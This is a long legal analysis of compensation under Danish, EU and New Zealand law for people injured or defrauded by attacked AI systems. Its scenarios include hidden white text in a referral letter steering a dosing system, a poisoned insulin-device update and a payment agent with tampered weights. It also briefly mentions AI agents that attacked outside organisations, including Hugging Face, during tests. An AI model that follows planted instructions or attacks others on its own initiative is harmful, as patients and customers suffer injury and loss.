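The hospital patient has the best claim of the three victims. The injury happened during treatment, the doubled dose was a gross error, and the technician found the instruction hidden in white text. If the system drafts the right dose in a test without that text, she has strong evidence of failure.

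She can also argue that an experienced specialist would have compared the draft with her previous prescription. The specialist rule takes account of the circumstances, so the region may answer that the doctor had forty drafts to review, but the patient needs to satisfy only one of the two rules.

The link between the dose and the bleed may be harder to prove. Steffensen (2025), in *Ansvar for skader forsaget af kunstig intelligens*, a Danish thesis on AI that detects tumours, points out that the system's answer, the doctor's judgement and the course of the disease often combine to cause an injury. People on the right dose of blood thinner sometimes have bleeds too. If 2 in 1,000 have one on the right dose and 5 in 1,000 on double the dose, the probability that the overdose caused this bleed is again 60 percent. With a smaller overdose, it could easily fall below 50 percent. The doctor's approval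 of the draft shouldn't matter, because the bleed would not have happened without the wrong draft.

She could also sue the manufacturer. If the 2024 directive applies, she could argue that a dosing system with no upper limit on the doses it drafts is defective, and the doctor's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. If the hospital had the system before 9 December 2026, she would have to rely on the Danish Act of 1989 and persuade a court that the software is a product.

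She has little reason to sue if the region pays, because a lawsuit could gain her little more than the deductible of about 9,000 kroner. She doesn't need a lawyer for the compensation claim, and Patienterstatningen warns that patients who want one must pay for it themselves.

### The insulin device at home

The woman with the insulin device probably can't use the compensation scheme. Iversen and Højsager consider almost the same case, an app for a smart insulin pen that a patient buys for use at home, and conclude that the scheme doesn't cover it.

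Their conclusion is right for a device that a person buys and uses entirely on her own, but it may not hold when a health professional is involved. Folketinget's *L 98 Teknisk gennemgang* (2018), a briefing on a bill to extend the scheme, explains that the extended scheme would cover all injuries from treatment by a health professional. If the woman's doctor had chosen the device, set her glucose targets and followed the readings, she could argue that the device's advice was part of the doctor's treatment. Her argument would be stronger if a hospital had lent her the device. Two women could therefore suffer the same injury from the same poisoned update, and only the one with the hospital's device would get compensation without a lawsuit.

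She has a good case against the manufacturer under the 2024 directive. She suffered a personal injury, and the manufacturer is responsible for the updates it sends out, even if an intruder corrupted them. Her main problem is proving that the device caused her injury, because the dose was only moderately too high and people with diabetes sometimes lose consciousness without any fault in their device.

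Comparing how the old and new versions handle her own readings would probably settle the matter, and the manufacturer has both versions. She can ask the court to order disclosure once she has made her claim plausible. Similar accidents among other users after the same update should be enough for that. If she is the first to complain, she may not be able to make her claim plausible without the evidence she is asking for. If the manufacturer has deleted the old version, she can rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, but she still has to show that a defect is likely. It's unclear whether a Danish court would regard a 43 percent chance as "likely".

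A patient who was careless herself fares worse under the directive than under the compensation scheme. The directive lets a manufacturer ask for a reduction because of ordinary negligence, such as ignoring a warning on the screen. The Danish Act, as published on Retsinformation, allows an award to be reduced only if the patient acted with intent or gross negligence.

### The payment agent

Of the three failures, the one that lost a customer 200,000 kroner is the easiest to prove. The money went to a stranger, and the model's digital fingerprint shows that somebody had changed the weights. But this is also the only case in which proving the failure leads to no compensation. Neither regime covers the customer, because he wasn't a patient and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

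His best claim is that the company was careless, or broke its contract with him, by using a model from a public download site without a check that would have taken minutes. *Erstatningsansvar for skader forvoldt af kunstig intelligens*, a Danish thesis on liability for AI, predicts that courts will apply the negligence standard strictly to those responsible for AI systems, or perhaps even impose liability without fault, and will ease the burden of proof because the technology is so complex. The prediction rests on analogies with older cases. Courts may well be strict with a company that skipped such a simple check, but they probably wouldn't impose liability without fault for a purely financial loss.

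EU payment law might also help him, because payment providers normally have to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise. The company would argue that he had authorised the agent to pay his invoices.

The table shows the result for each victim, assuming that the products came onto the market after the 2024 directive began to apply and that Denmark has implemented it.

| Victim and regime | Covered? | What the victim must prove | Who pays | What the victim loses |
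|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patient, patient compensation | Yes, because the injury happened during hospital treatment | The system failed or a specialist would have stopped the dose, and the overdose probably caused the bleed | The region | The deductible |
| Hospital patient, product liability | Yes, because software is a product and she has a personal injury | A defect, such as the lack of a dose limit, and its link to the bleed | The manufacturer | Legal costs that the court doesn't award her |
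| Insulin user, patient compensation | Probably not, because she bought the device herself | The device was part of a health professional's treatment, and it failed and caused the fall | The region, if she succeeds | Everything if she fails, otherwise the deductible |
| Insulin user, product liability | Yes, because the manufacturer controls its updates | A defect and its link to the fall, with help from the presumptions | The manufacturer, or its importer or representative in the EU | Legal costs, or everything if those liable are bankrupt |
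| Payment customer, patient compensation | No, because there was no treatment | Nothing would be enough | Nobody | 200,000 kroner |
| Payment customer, product liability | No, because the loss is purely financial | Nothing would be enough | Nobody under the directive | 200,000 kroner, unless negligence, contract or payment law helps |

### Treatment delayed by a hospital-wide attack

An attacker can also injure patients without making any system give a wrong answer. Suppose somebody locks a hospital's computers and demands a ransom. A man arrives with a stroke, but the doctors can't open his scans, so he gets treatment two hours late. In this example, nobody doubts that the systems failed or that there was an attack.

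The equipment-failure rule should cover him if the scanner or the software that displays the images stopped working, because both are equipment for examining patients. It should still apply if a region objects that the rule refers to equipment "used" in treatment and that nobody could use either one. That reading would be perverse, because it would also exclude a ventilator that won't start. It's less clear whether the rule covers the hospital's email or staff rota, even if losing them slowed everything down.

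It is also unclear what happens when the hospital turns off a working system as a precaution. If technicians find a hidden instruction in one letter and shut down the dosing system for three days, patients who wait longer for their medicine are harmed by a sensible decision. They could argue that the hospital had to shut the system down because it was unsafe, and that being unsafe is a failure. This argument is reasonable, but it stretches the meaning of "failure".

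The specialist rule offers less help because it takes account of the conditions the doctors worked under. Muskelsvindfonden's *Højesteret Læger kunne reelt ikke ordinere dyrt lægemiddel til børn med muskelsvind* (2022) describes a Supreme Court case in which parents argued that doctors should have prescribed Spinraza, an expensive drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The national medicines council had recommended against the drug as standard treatment, and regional bodies had turned down applications for individual children. The court found that the doctors could not in practice have prescribed it. By the same logic, a specialist can't be expected to act on a scan that they are unable to open.

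Section 20(2) of the Danish Act makes one exception. The circumstances don't limit a patient's claim under the specialist rule if the hospital failed to comply with sections 85 to 85 b of the Health Act. If a delay breached one of those sections, the patient could therefore claim even though the doctors did all they could during the attack.

The stroke patient could also sue the maker of the software through which the attacker got in. If the software displays scans, its maker should have foreseen that a shutdown could injure patients. The maker of an ordinary office program would have a better chance of persuading a court that late stroke treatment was too remote a consequence.

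Under any of these rules, he still has to show that the delay caused his disability. Suppose 40 of 100 such patients end up disabled after prompt treatment and 50 after a two-hour delay. The delay then caused 10 of the 50 disabilities, or 20 percent. If the Association or a court has only these rates, none of the 50 will get compensation. He would need more specific evidence, such as an early scan showing brain tissue that the doctors could still have saved when he arrived.

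## Rules made for wrongdoers who cannot be found or cannot pay

The payment customer gets nothing from either regime, and the insulin user could win her case against a manufacturer that has since gone bankrupt. Victims outside computing have long faced the same problems, because drivers flee after accidents and robbers often cannot pay damages. Some legal systems therefore have schemes that pay the victim in the wrongdoer's place or without requiring that there be a wrongdoer.

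| Scheme | What triggers payment | Losses it covers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor guarantee funds (EU) | An unidentified or uninsured vehicle caused the damage | Personal injury, and property damage with exceptions | Usually the motor insurers |
| State compensation for crime victims (Denmark) | A breach of the Penal Code caused the injury | Personal injury, and very little else | The state |
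| Accident compensation (New Zealand) | An accident or medical treatment caused the injury | Personal injury | A public fund that collects levies and receives tax money |

### Hit-and-run drivers

Article 10 of the Motor Insurance Directive (*Directive 2009/103/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2009) requires every EU member state to have a body that compensates victims of unidentified or uninsured vehicles. The body must pay at least up to the minimum cover required for motor insurance. For personal injuries, the 2021 amendment set that minimum at 1.3 million euros per injured person or 6.45 million euros per accident.

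The victim can apply to this body directly, and no state may require her to show that the person liable can't or won't pay. According to the preamble, the body is better placed than the victim to pursue whoever caused the accident. The same reasoning would apply to someone injured by a hacked AI system, who is even less able to trace the hacker than a pedestrian is to trace a driver.

But the fund pays when nobody can identify the *vehicle*. In the three AI cases, everyone knows which system caused the harm, and only the attacker is unknown. A stolen car is therefore a better comparison. If a thief hits a pedestrian and runs away, the car can still be identified, and it normally has an insurer. The directive lets states make the guarantee fund pay instead of the insurer, but under either arrangement the pedestrian can be compensated without anyone catching the thief.

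In some countries, motor insurance excludes the most serious cases of drivers hurting people on purpose. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) allows these countries to keep the exclusion only if victims get compensation as close as possible to what they would otherwise have received. The driver's intention may therefore change who pays, but it should make little difference to the victim. A victim of an attacked AI system would want the same rule, because she often can't tell whether there was an attack.

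Motor guarantee funds work because nearly every car has compulsory insurance, so the fund pays only for the exceptions. EU law has no general requirement for operators of AI systems to be insured. A fund for AI harm would therefore have to pay a much larger share of the claims, unless lawmakers also made insurance compulsory.

The motor model fits best when nobody can trace an AI system to its operator. Suppose someone rents servers under a false name and releases an agent online that disrupts a clinic's equipment and injures a patient. The agent resembles an unidentified vehicle, so a fund would be the natural source of compensation.

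Fraud would be a problem for any such fund. A motorist who scrapes his own car against a wall can blame a stranger who drove off, so states may limit or exclude compensation for property damage by unidentified vehicles. They may not exclude it if the fund has paid for significant injuries from the same accident, though they may make the owner bear up to 500 euros of the damage. Similarly, an AI customer could send money to a friend and claim that a hidden instruction made his agent do it. The payment customer has better evidence than most, because his agent's altered weights don't match the developer's fingerprint, and a fund would have reason to demand such evidence before paying.

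A hacked self-driving car would normally count as a vehicle, so the existing insurance rules would apply. A delivery robot that travels at walking pace would not count, because the definition requires a top speed above 14 kilometres an hour for heavier vehicles and above 25 for light ones. States may still open their guarantee funds to people injured by motor equipment outside the definition. Denmark could therefore use its existing fund to cover at least this kind of AI harm.

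### Victims of crime

Danish state compensation for crime victims seems a closer match to cyberattacks, because it deals with people who break the criminal law. Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erstatning fra staten til ofre for forbrydelser*, the consolidated Act of November 2025, requires the state to compensate personal injuries caused by Penal Code offences committed in Denmark. Under section 6, the state pays even if the offender is unknown, can't be found, is under 15 or isn't accountable for their actions. The state then takes over the victim's claim against the offender.

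The justice minister said in an answer published by Folketinget that the scheme spares victims from having to pursue or have contact with the offender. Victims don't need to have tried to collect the money from the offender first, according to the Danish authorities' guidance on the European e-Justice Portal, *Hvis mit krav skal behandles i dette land*. A victim therefore has the same right whether the attacker is unknown, penniless or hiding abroad.

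However, she has to show that a crime caused her injury. If the offender is unknown, the Criminal Injuries Compensation Board (Erstatningsnævnet) assesses this itself, although it normally follows the police's view. Under the equipment-failure rule, the patient has to show only that the equipment failed. The hospital patient could show the Board the white text in the referral letter, but the Board might suspect that it was a note left over from the clinic's software. The woman with the insulin device would need evidence that somebody had altered the training data. If a batch of faulty sensors had caused the same error, the criminal injuries scheme would normally pay her nothing.

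The Act covers offenders whom a court can't punish, such as children, but the offender still has to be a person. If an agent acting on its own, like those that attacked Hugging Face, injured a patient, the victim would have to show that a person had breached the Penal Code, perhaps by negligently causing serious injury.

The Act should cover an injury in a Danish hospital even if the attacker typed the instruction in another country. It covers offences committed outside Denmark only in special cases, but Danish criminal law also treats an offence that depends on its result as committed where the result occurs.

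The time limit is a harder problem, because the victim must normally report the crime to the police within 72 hours and the technician found the hidden line only after several weeks. The Board can waive the requirement if the circumstances justify it, and nearly always does when the police catch and prosecute the offender despite the late report. Here there is no offender to prosecute, so the patient would have to rely on the stronger argument that nobody could have reported the crime before it was discovered.

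She also has to apply within two years of the offence or, if the police investigated, of their decision to stop. The Board normally waits for the police to finish, so if they shelve the case quickly, it will usually consider her claim sooner, though probably with less evidence.

The state pays only what insurance or other real compensation doesn't cover. The hospital patient would gain little, since the region already pays nearly all her loss. The region couldn't recover its payment from the state either, because section 7 excludes recourse claims. The scheme is more useful to people who aren't covered by patient compensation, such as the insulin user and a surgeon injured by a hacked robot. The surgeon's employer has compulsory insurance against work injuries, but the Board could still pay for his pain and suffering and for certain lost earnings.

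The scheme doesn't cover financial loss from fraud, so the state won't repay the 200,000 kroner that the payment customer's agent sent to a thief. If a mugger had broken the customer's arm and taken 200 kroner from his pocket, the state could have compensated him for both.

### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand goes further than either scheme by compensating most injuries regardless of who caused them. Under its Accident Compensation Act 2001, a public body pays people injured in almost any kind of accident and people with a *treatment injury*. A treatment injury is one that medical treatment caused but that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment.

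Section 33 defines treatment to include the failure of equipment, devices and tools used in the treatment process, whether they fail at the time or later. Like the Danish Act, it doesn't define failure, but a New Zealand patient's claim depends less on the meaning of that word because treatment also includes diagnosis, decisions about treatment, failure to treat someone in time, and administrative systems that directly support the treatment.

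The hospital patient could argue that the decision to give her a double dose caused the bleed, and that a bleed from a double dose isn't an ordinary consequence of treatment. She wouldn't have to show that software is equipment. The stroke patient could rely on the delay, whether the attack disabled a scanner or the staff rota. Both would still have to prove that the treatment or delay caused the injury, so New Zealand's rules don't avoid the problem of patients who might have become just as ill anyway.

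Implants are an exception to this generous approach. Section 33 excludes the failure of an implant if wear and tear or an "intervening act" caused it. The exclusion makes sense for a hip joint that breaks when its owner falls off a ladder. But an attack on a pacemaker also looks like an intervening act, so a patient whose pacemaker fails because it is hacked could be worse off than one whose pacemaker fails by itself. It is doubtful that the equipment rule would cover her, though she might be covered on another ground.

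The woman with the insulin device would very probably get compensation for her broken hip. An accident includes an external force acting on the body, and the Act expressly counts gravity as such a force. Because she fell, she wouldn't need to mention the device. Her claim could be harder if the same poisoned update had instead caused low blood sugar that damaged her brain while she lay in bed. Without a fall, she would have to show a treatment injury, which requires treatment by a registered health professional or at such a person's direction.

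In return for this cover, New Zealanders lose the right to sue for damages over injuries that the scheme covers (section 317), although they may still seek exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct. The scheme normally replaces 80 percent of lost earnings, up to a ceiling, and doesn't pay ordinary damages for pain and suffering. Denmark couldn't copy the bar on lawsuits in full, because the 2024 directive entitles injured people to claim from the makers of defective products.

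The payment customer would get nothing in New Zealand either, since he has lost money and not suffered an injury.

### A named attacker who won't pay

Even if the police quickly name the attacker, that may not help the victims. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Two days later, the FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean state hacking group TraderTraitor (Stone, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance*).

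Cryptocurrency platforms froze 2.7 billion dollars of the stolen money. By 12 November the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain 1.2 billion of that (Greig 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). The other 3.6 billion dollars, 57 percent of the stolen money, had not been frozen, and the hackers were still laundering stolen funds.

Naming the hackers had some value, since the FBI also published the addresses where they kept the money and asked companies to block transactions. But the recovery depended on tracing the coins, which investigators can sometimes do without knowing who holds them. Tracing cannot restore an injured patient's health, and a judgment against North Korea would be worth very little to her unless she found North Korean assets that a court could seize.

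Binance repaid its customers with its own money, and by early November it said it had replaced about 95 percent of the affected funds. Its emergency fund held about 500 million dollars on 3 December, or 8 percent of the amount stolen (Brooks, 2026, *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*). The customers therefore depended on the exchange being able and willing to pay, and the company that lost 200,000 kroner of its customer's money may be neither.

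A compensation rule should therefore cover harm by attackers who are known but cannot be made to pay. The Danish crime-victim scheme does this for personal injuries, but the European Parliament's 2020 proposal for AI did so only in part.

### The operator as guarantor

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission on liability for new technologies suggested applying these older schemes to technologies such as AI. It said that wherever lawmakers made insurance compulsory for a technology, they should also set up a compensation fund for damage by unidentified or uninsured technology, possibly modelled on the motor guarantee funds. Such a fund would help people who have a valid claim but can't collect the money.

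The group also recognised that victims of hacking often can't identify the attacker. It suggested treating people with serious personal injuries from cybercrime like victims of violent crime, as far as the offences were comparable. Denmark already comes close to this, because compensation under its Act doesn't depend on the means used to commit the crime. The proposal would have mattered more in countries that compensate only victims of violence, where an official might doubt that changing a line of text counted as violence.

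In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed making the operator of an AI system pay for harm the system caused. An operator was someone who had some control over the system's risk and benefited from running it, such as a hospital or a payment company. A company that continuously supplied the system's data and technical support could also be an operator. The proposal was a recommendation to the Commission and never became law.

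Operators of high-risk systems would have been liable even if they were not at fault, except in cases of force majeure. The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators* gives medical care and self-driving cars as examples of high-risk uses. Operators of other systems could have escaped liability by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed available updates.

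Under Article 8(3) of the draft, the operator of one of these other systems would "nonetheless" be liable if a third party had interfered with the system by changing its functioning or its effects and was "untraceable or impecunious". The most natural reading is that even a careful operator would have had to pay. A defence lawyer could have argued that the clause only stopped the operator from blaming the attacker, and that liability still required the operator to have been careless, but the clause would then have added little to the ordinary rules.

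On the natural reading, the payment customer would finally have had a defendant who couldn't avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. He would still have had to show that his loss was covered by the draft, which applied to harm to life, health and property, and to immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Stolen money might have counted as lost property, but this was open to dispute.

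Article 8(3) would have reversed the usual incentives. A manufacturer sued over a defective product has reason to blame a hacker, while the victim has reason to focus on the product. Under the clause, the victim would have wanted to prove an attack, and a careful operator would have wanted to prove an ordinary error. A victim who couldn't tell which had occurred might have lost her case, even though her injury was the same. Liability without fault for high-risk systems would have avoided this problem because the operator would have had to pay in both cases.

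Operators fairly objected that, under the clause, a small clinic could take every precaution and still have to pay for a stranger's crime, and that whether it had to pay would depend on how much money the stranger had. The best reply is that the clinic chose to use the system, benefits from it and can buy insurance, while none of this is true of the patient. This reply is persuasive for a hospital or a payment company, but less so for a small business that runs a free chatbot, especially if insurers refuse to cover it.

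The wording also left a gap, as the Binance theft shows. Read literally, the clause would have protected customers robbed by an unknown hacker but not those robbed by North Korea, which is neither untraceable nor short of money after stealing billions. A court might have stretched "untraceable" to cover hackers whose individual names nobody knew. A better clause would apply whenever the victim can't reasonably collect from the attacker.

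### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission's more cautious proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have kept negligence as the basis for claims but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, they would have presumed that a defendant's negligence had led to the system's harmful output.

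This would have helped a victim whose attacker got in through a known weakness a company had left open, but not a victim in a case where everyone except the attacker had been careful. The proposal therefore wasn't a substitute for the Parliament's clause, although politicians now often talk as if the directive would have filled the whole gap.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. According to Euronews (2025), technology industry representatives argued that the new Product Liability Directive already dealt with liability, while consumer groups wanted the additional rules. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that a study for the Parliament had recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on liability for all software. Such a regulation would have spared victims a dispute about whether a program counted as AI.

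The proposal formally ended in October 2025. In December the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted by a large majority against challenging the withdrawal in court. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, the centre-right's opposition was decisive, and progressive members gave way to protect their position in another lawsuit.

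### The dispute in autumn 2026

The Parliament discussed the subject again on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside organisations during tests that summer. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should be as liable as its manufacturer. She also wanted the rules to cover the development and testing of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

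Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued in an interview that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, who still have to prove fault and causation when a system makes its own decisions.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. In Kokalari's view, Europe's AI developers are already losing ground to American and Chinese rivals, and the Socialists and Greens who want more rules are out of touch with reality. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Síkela added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

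The divide over liability is not simply between left and right. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

The 2024 directive already treats software like a charger, which weakens the charger comparison. But van Sparrentak's demand about testing addresses a gap. A manufacturer isn't liable under that directive for a product it hasn't yet placed on the market or put into service, and a company such as Hugging Face can't claim under it. Jahangir also interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI governance, who said that several members of the Parliament see gaps in the protection of people and businesses harmed by AI companies' experiments.

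Benifei's point about fines is a good answer to Kokalari's reliance on the AI Act. The argument about competitiveness deserves more weight, because uncertain liability can deter a small developer more than a large one. But it concerns how much liability Europe can bear, and doesn't show that victims already have enough protection.

Neither side has shown how its position would help a victim when the attacker cannot be found and everyone else was careful. Reviving the 2022 text would not help her. She would need a guarantor, as in the 2020 draft, or a compensation fund.

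### What member states may already do

Member states can act before the EU settles this dispute. Article 8(5) of the 2024 directive allows them to use existing compensation schemes for particular sectors, or create new ones, when victims can't get compensation because no business is liable or because the liable businesses are insolvent or no longer exist. These schemes should preferably not use public money.

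This would help the insulin user if the manufacturer went bankrupt. It might also help someone injured by a hidden trigger that no test could have found. Under the Danish draft, the manufacturer would have a defence against that person's claim, but the device could still be defective, and Article 8(5) refers to people injured by defective products. Denmark could keep the defence and pay the victim through a scheme.

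The clause doesn't cover every victim of an attack. It applies only if the device was defective, and a device with reasonable security may not be defective even if an attacker got past it. The clause is also only a permission, and a fairly modest one, because the directive doesn't affect compensation schemes outside liability law anyway. Denmark could, for example, let the Patient Compensation Association handle claims from people injured by medical devices they use at home, whether or not the device was defective. The insulin user could then bring a claim there without a doctor's involvement.

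## Who bears the cost, and what happens when one attack injures many

The main objection to compensating people regardless of what caused their injury is that the company whose weak security let the attacker in may never pay, and so has less reason to prevent the next attack.

Suppose that better protection of its training data would cost the insulin manufacturer 2 million kroner a year and lower the yearly chance of a successful attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. If an attack would do 500 million kroner of harm, the protection would prevent an average of 5 million kroner of harm a year, well above its cost. A manufacturer that expects to pay for all the harm will buy it. One that expects to pay for a tenth of the harm would save only 500,000 kroner a year, so it has no financial reason to buy it. The same is true of a company with assets of 50 million kroner, because it can't lose more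 than that.

Under Danish law, the manufacturer may still have to pay, because a region that has compensated a patient can seek recourse against it. The objection therefore depends largely on whether regions do so and succeed.

### From the region to the manufacturer

When the Association accepts a claim for failed equipment, the region has to pay as soon as the time for appeals runs out. The region must then assess for itself whether the manufacturer is liable, according to Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 371 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (2023). For injuries from medicines, the state pays the compensation. In those cases, the Association sends the health ministry an opinion on the chances of recourse, and the ministry sues if it sees a reasonable prospect of winning. Justitsministeriet's answer mentions no such opinion for equipment.

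A member of parliament asked whether the new directive would allow more recourse against device makers. The justice ministry replied that the authorities already seek recourse to a relevant extent, but it gave no figures, so it's unclear how much the regions recover, if anything.

The figures for medicines are old. By the end of 2006, the Association had accepted 381 claims for medicine injuries. According to Ministeriet for Sundhed og Forebyggelse's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 183 (Alm. del)*, from June 2008, the government's lawyers had by then reviewed the chances of recourse in 62 cases. The state had sued in one of them, for 1,316,715 kroner, and was awaiting judgment. In another, it had recovered 55,666 kroner by agreement. A letter published by Folketinget shows that the next year the health minister followed the lawyers' advice not to sue the makers of Omniscan and Magnevist, two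 contrast agents used in scans.

Recourse should be easier for equipment than for medicines, because most medicine injuries are known and unavoidable side effects of a product that isn't defective. But the mismatch that the 2008 answer describes also exists for equipment. The state pays patients on lenient terms but has to claim from manufacturers on strict ones, so it will usually bear most of the cost.

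Metal-on-metal hip implants caused the largest recent series of equipment injuries in Denmark. They accounted for 194 of the 242 equipment-failure claims that the Association accepted in 2012 and 2013, according to a minister's answer published by Folketinget. Some of the cases involved hips that DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, had withdrawn. A second such answer puts the number of people in Denmark with DePuy's ASR hip at 618. Neither answer shows whether the regions recovered any money.

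In the United States, DePuy agreed to pay roughly 250,000 dollars to each of an estimated 8,000 patients who had needed their ASR hips removed or replaced, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. That comes to about 2 billion dollars. The two companies later agreed to pay another 120 million dollars to settle allegations by 46 attorneys general that DePuy had unlawfully promoted its metal hips, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice (*New Hampshire Joins 44 States, District of Columbia, in Settlement*, 2019).

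Sums like these give a manufacturer a strong reason to test its next implant properly. But Johnson & Johnson withdrew the ASR hip in 2010, before it agreed to the big settlement, because data showed that the hip failed sooner than older ones. Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed.

An English case shows how a region could lose. More than 300 patients sued DePuy over another metal hip, a version of its Pinnacle system. Surgeons could choose between several materials for this system, according to the court's press summary, *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2018). Kennedys, DePuy's law firm, reports that after a four-month trial the High Court held that the metal version was not defective under the British act that implemented the 1985 directive.

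The ruling doesn't bind Danish courts. But a Danish patient with a hip like this might get compensation because the hip failed, and the region might then lose its claim against the manufacturer because a product can fail without being defective. The same could happen after an attack on a dosing system with reasonable security. The region would have to pay the patient and could recover the money only from the attacker.

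### The investigation comes back

To win a recourse claim, the region has to prove that the equipment was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The scheme did not require the patient to prove either. The Association's file may not help much, because the Association didn't need to know why the equipment failed.

Several organisations hold the evidence. In the referral letter case, the region runs the hospital, so it should have the letter, the drafted dose and the record of the doctor's approval. The manufacturer has the earlier versions of the model, its test results and any reports of similar attacks. Only the clinic, the conversion service and the portal can show where the hidden line entered the letter. A year or more may pass before the region has paid and starts asking for evidence, and any of them may have deleted its logs by then.

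Article 5 of the 2024 directive allows claims by those who have taken over the injured person's rights, so a region that has done so should be able to use the same disclosure rules and presumptions as the patient. The Danish Act, as published by Retsinformation, expressly transfers a medicine patient's product liability claim to the health ministry (section 53). Its chapter on treatment injuries has no provision as clear for the regions, so a manufacturer might dispute whether they have taken over the patient's rights. The regions have the better argument, since section 28 presupposes that they can seek recourse under the product liability rules.

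Even a good claim may not be worth pursuing. Suppose a region has paid a patient 291,070 kroner, has a 40 percent chance of winning against the manufacturer, and would spend an unrecoverable 200,000 kroner on lawyers and experts. On average, the region would win about 116,000 kroner, which is less than it would spend. If the same weakness had injured 1,000 patients, their claims together would be worth about 116 million kroner, and much of the expert evidence would apply to all of them. Recourse therefore puts more pressure on manufacturers after a large attack than after a series of small ones that nobody connects.

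### Does no-fault compensation make people careless?

The evidence from other fields is mixed. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states from 1970 to 1998, when some states restricted lawsuits between drivers and had injured people claim from their own insurers instead. Road deaths rose by several percent where states reduced drivers' liability in this way, even though drivers, unlike manufacturers, already have a reason to be careful because they risk their own lives in a crash.

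*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty can't sue over negligent treatment but their family members can. Some bases closed their hospitals, which moved patients to civilian ones, where soldiers can sue too. Comparing these groups gave suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on inpatient care by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

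Neither study concerns software makers. The military hospitals resemble Danish ones, whose staff rarely face lawsuits from patients, which gives some reason to think the Danish scheme doesn't make doctors careless. The traffic study raises more concern about carelessness among manufacturers, although they remain liable under Danish law, unlike many of the drivers in the study. That difference may matter little if regions hardly ever seek recourse from manufacturers.

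The regions also have a reason to prevent attacks, because they pay for equipment failures. They run the hospitals and buy the equipment, so a region could refuse to buy a dosing system unless the manufacturer agrees to keep the system's logs, hand them over after an injury and repay any compensation the region pays because of an attack. The region would then not have to prove a defect to be repaid.

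So far, the regions have had little financial reason to insist on this. The awards Patienterstatningen recorded for 2025 come to about 258,000 kroner per claim accepted that year. If the 18 equipment-failure claims cost as much as the average, they account for less than 5 million of the 899 million kroner awarded.

Defenders of no-fault compensation can also reply that regulators should provide the deterrence. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt and can require a manufacturer to repair every device at once. The ASR hip offers some support, because data on early failures led to its withdrawal.

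But regulators have to learn about failures first. In December 2018, a member of the Danish parliament asked the health minister how Denmark would end the under-reporting of faults in medical devices, according to Sundheds- og Ældreministeriet's *Samrådsspørgsmål V* (2018). Two months later, the minister told parliament that neither the Association nor the Danish Medicines Agency kept figures on how many compensation cases involved withdrawn devices. The 494 equipment-failure claims the Association had accepted in ten years could have been a useful source of warnings. Attacks on AI systems are even easier to miss, because a nurse who would report a broken pump may not recognise a slightly wrong dose as a device fault.

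### One update, thousands of patients

Equipment usually injures people one at a time. According to Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, a small Danish hospital set a record in 2019 by performing 426 operations with its surgical robot, little more than one a day. If somebody attacked that robot, the hospital could stop using it after the first injuries. But a software update can reach every device that sets doses overnight, and users may take wrong doses for weeks before anyone sees a pattern.

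Suppose the regions have lent 50,000 patients an AI insulin device, so the compensation scheme covers them. A poisoned update then makes the device recommend too much insulin. The numbers of injured patients and the losses in the table are invented. The payments account for the 2025 deductible of 8,930 kroner, and the last column compares them with all awards for treatment injuries that year.

| Injured patients | Loss per patient (kroner) | Total loss | Total compensation | Share of 2025 awards |
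|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 80 million | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 120 million | 31 million | 3% |
| 2,000 | 260,000 | 520 million | 502 million | 56% |
| 500 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 million | 996 million | 111% |

The patients in the first row would get nothing, like the claimants in 951 cases that the Association rejected in 2025 because the loss was too small. The percentage deductible that Danske Regioner supported would help these patients most.

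If an attack seriously injured 2,000 people, the Association would accept more than a hundred times as many equipment-failure claims as it did in 2025. The regions could probably absorb the cost together, since awards for treatment at public hospitals already come to about 640 million kroner a year. If only one region's patients had the device, that region would find the cost much harder to absorb. Without insurance, it would have to pay 502 million kroner from its own budget.

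Delay could be as serious a problem as money. If 10,000 people claimed, the Association would receive 60 percent more claims than in a normal year. It could save time by deciding only once whether the update was a failure, but it would still have to assess whether the update caused each patient's injury.

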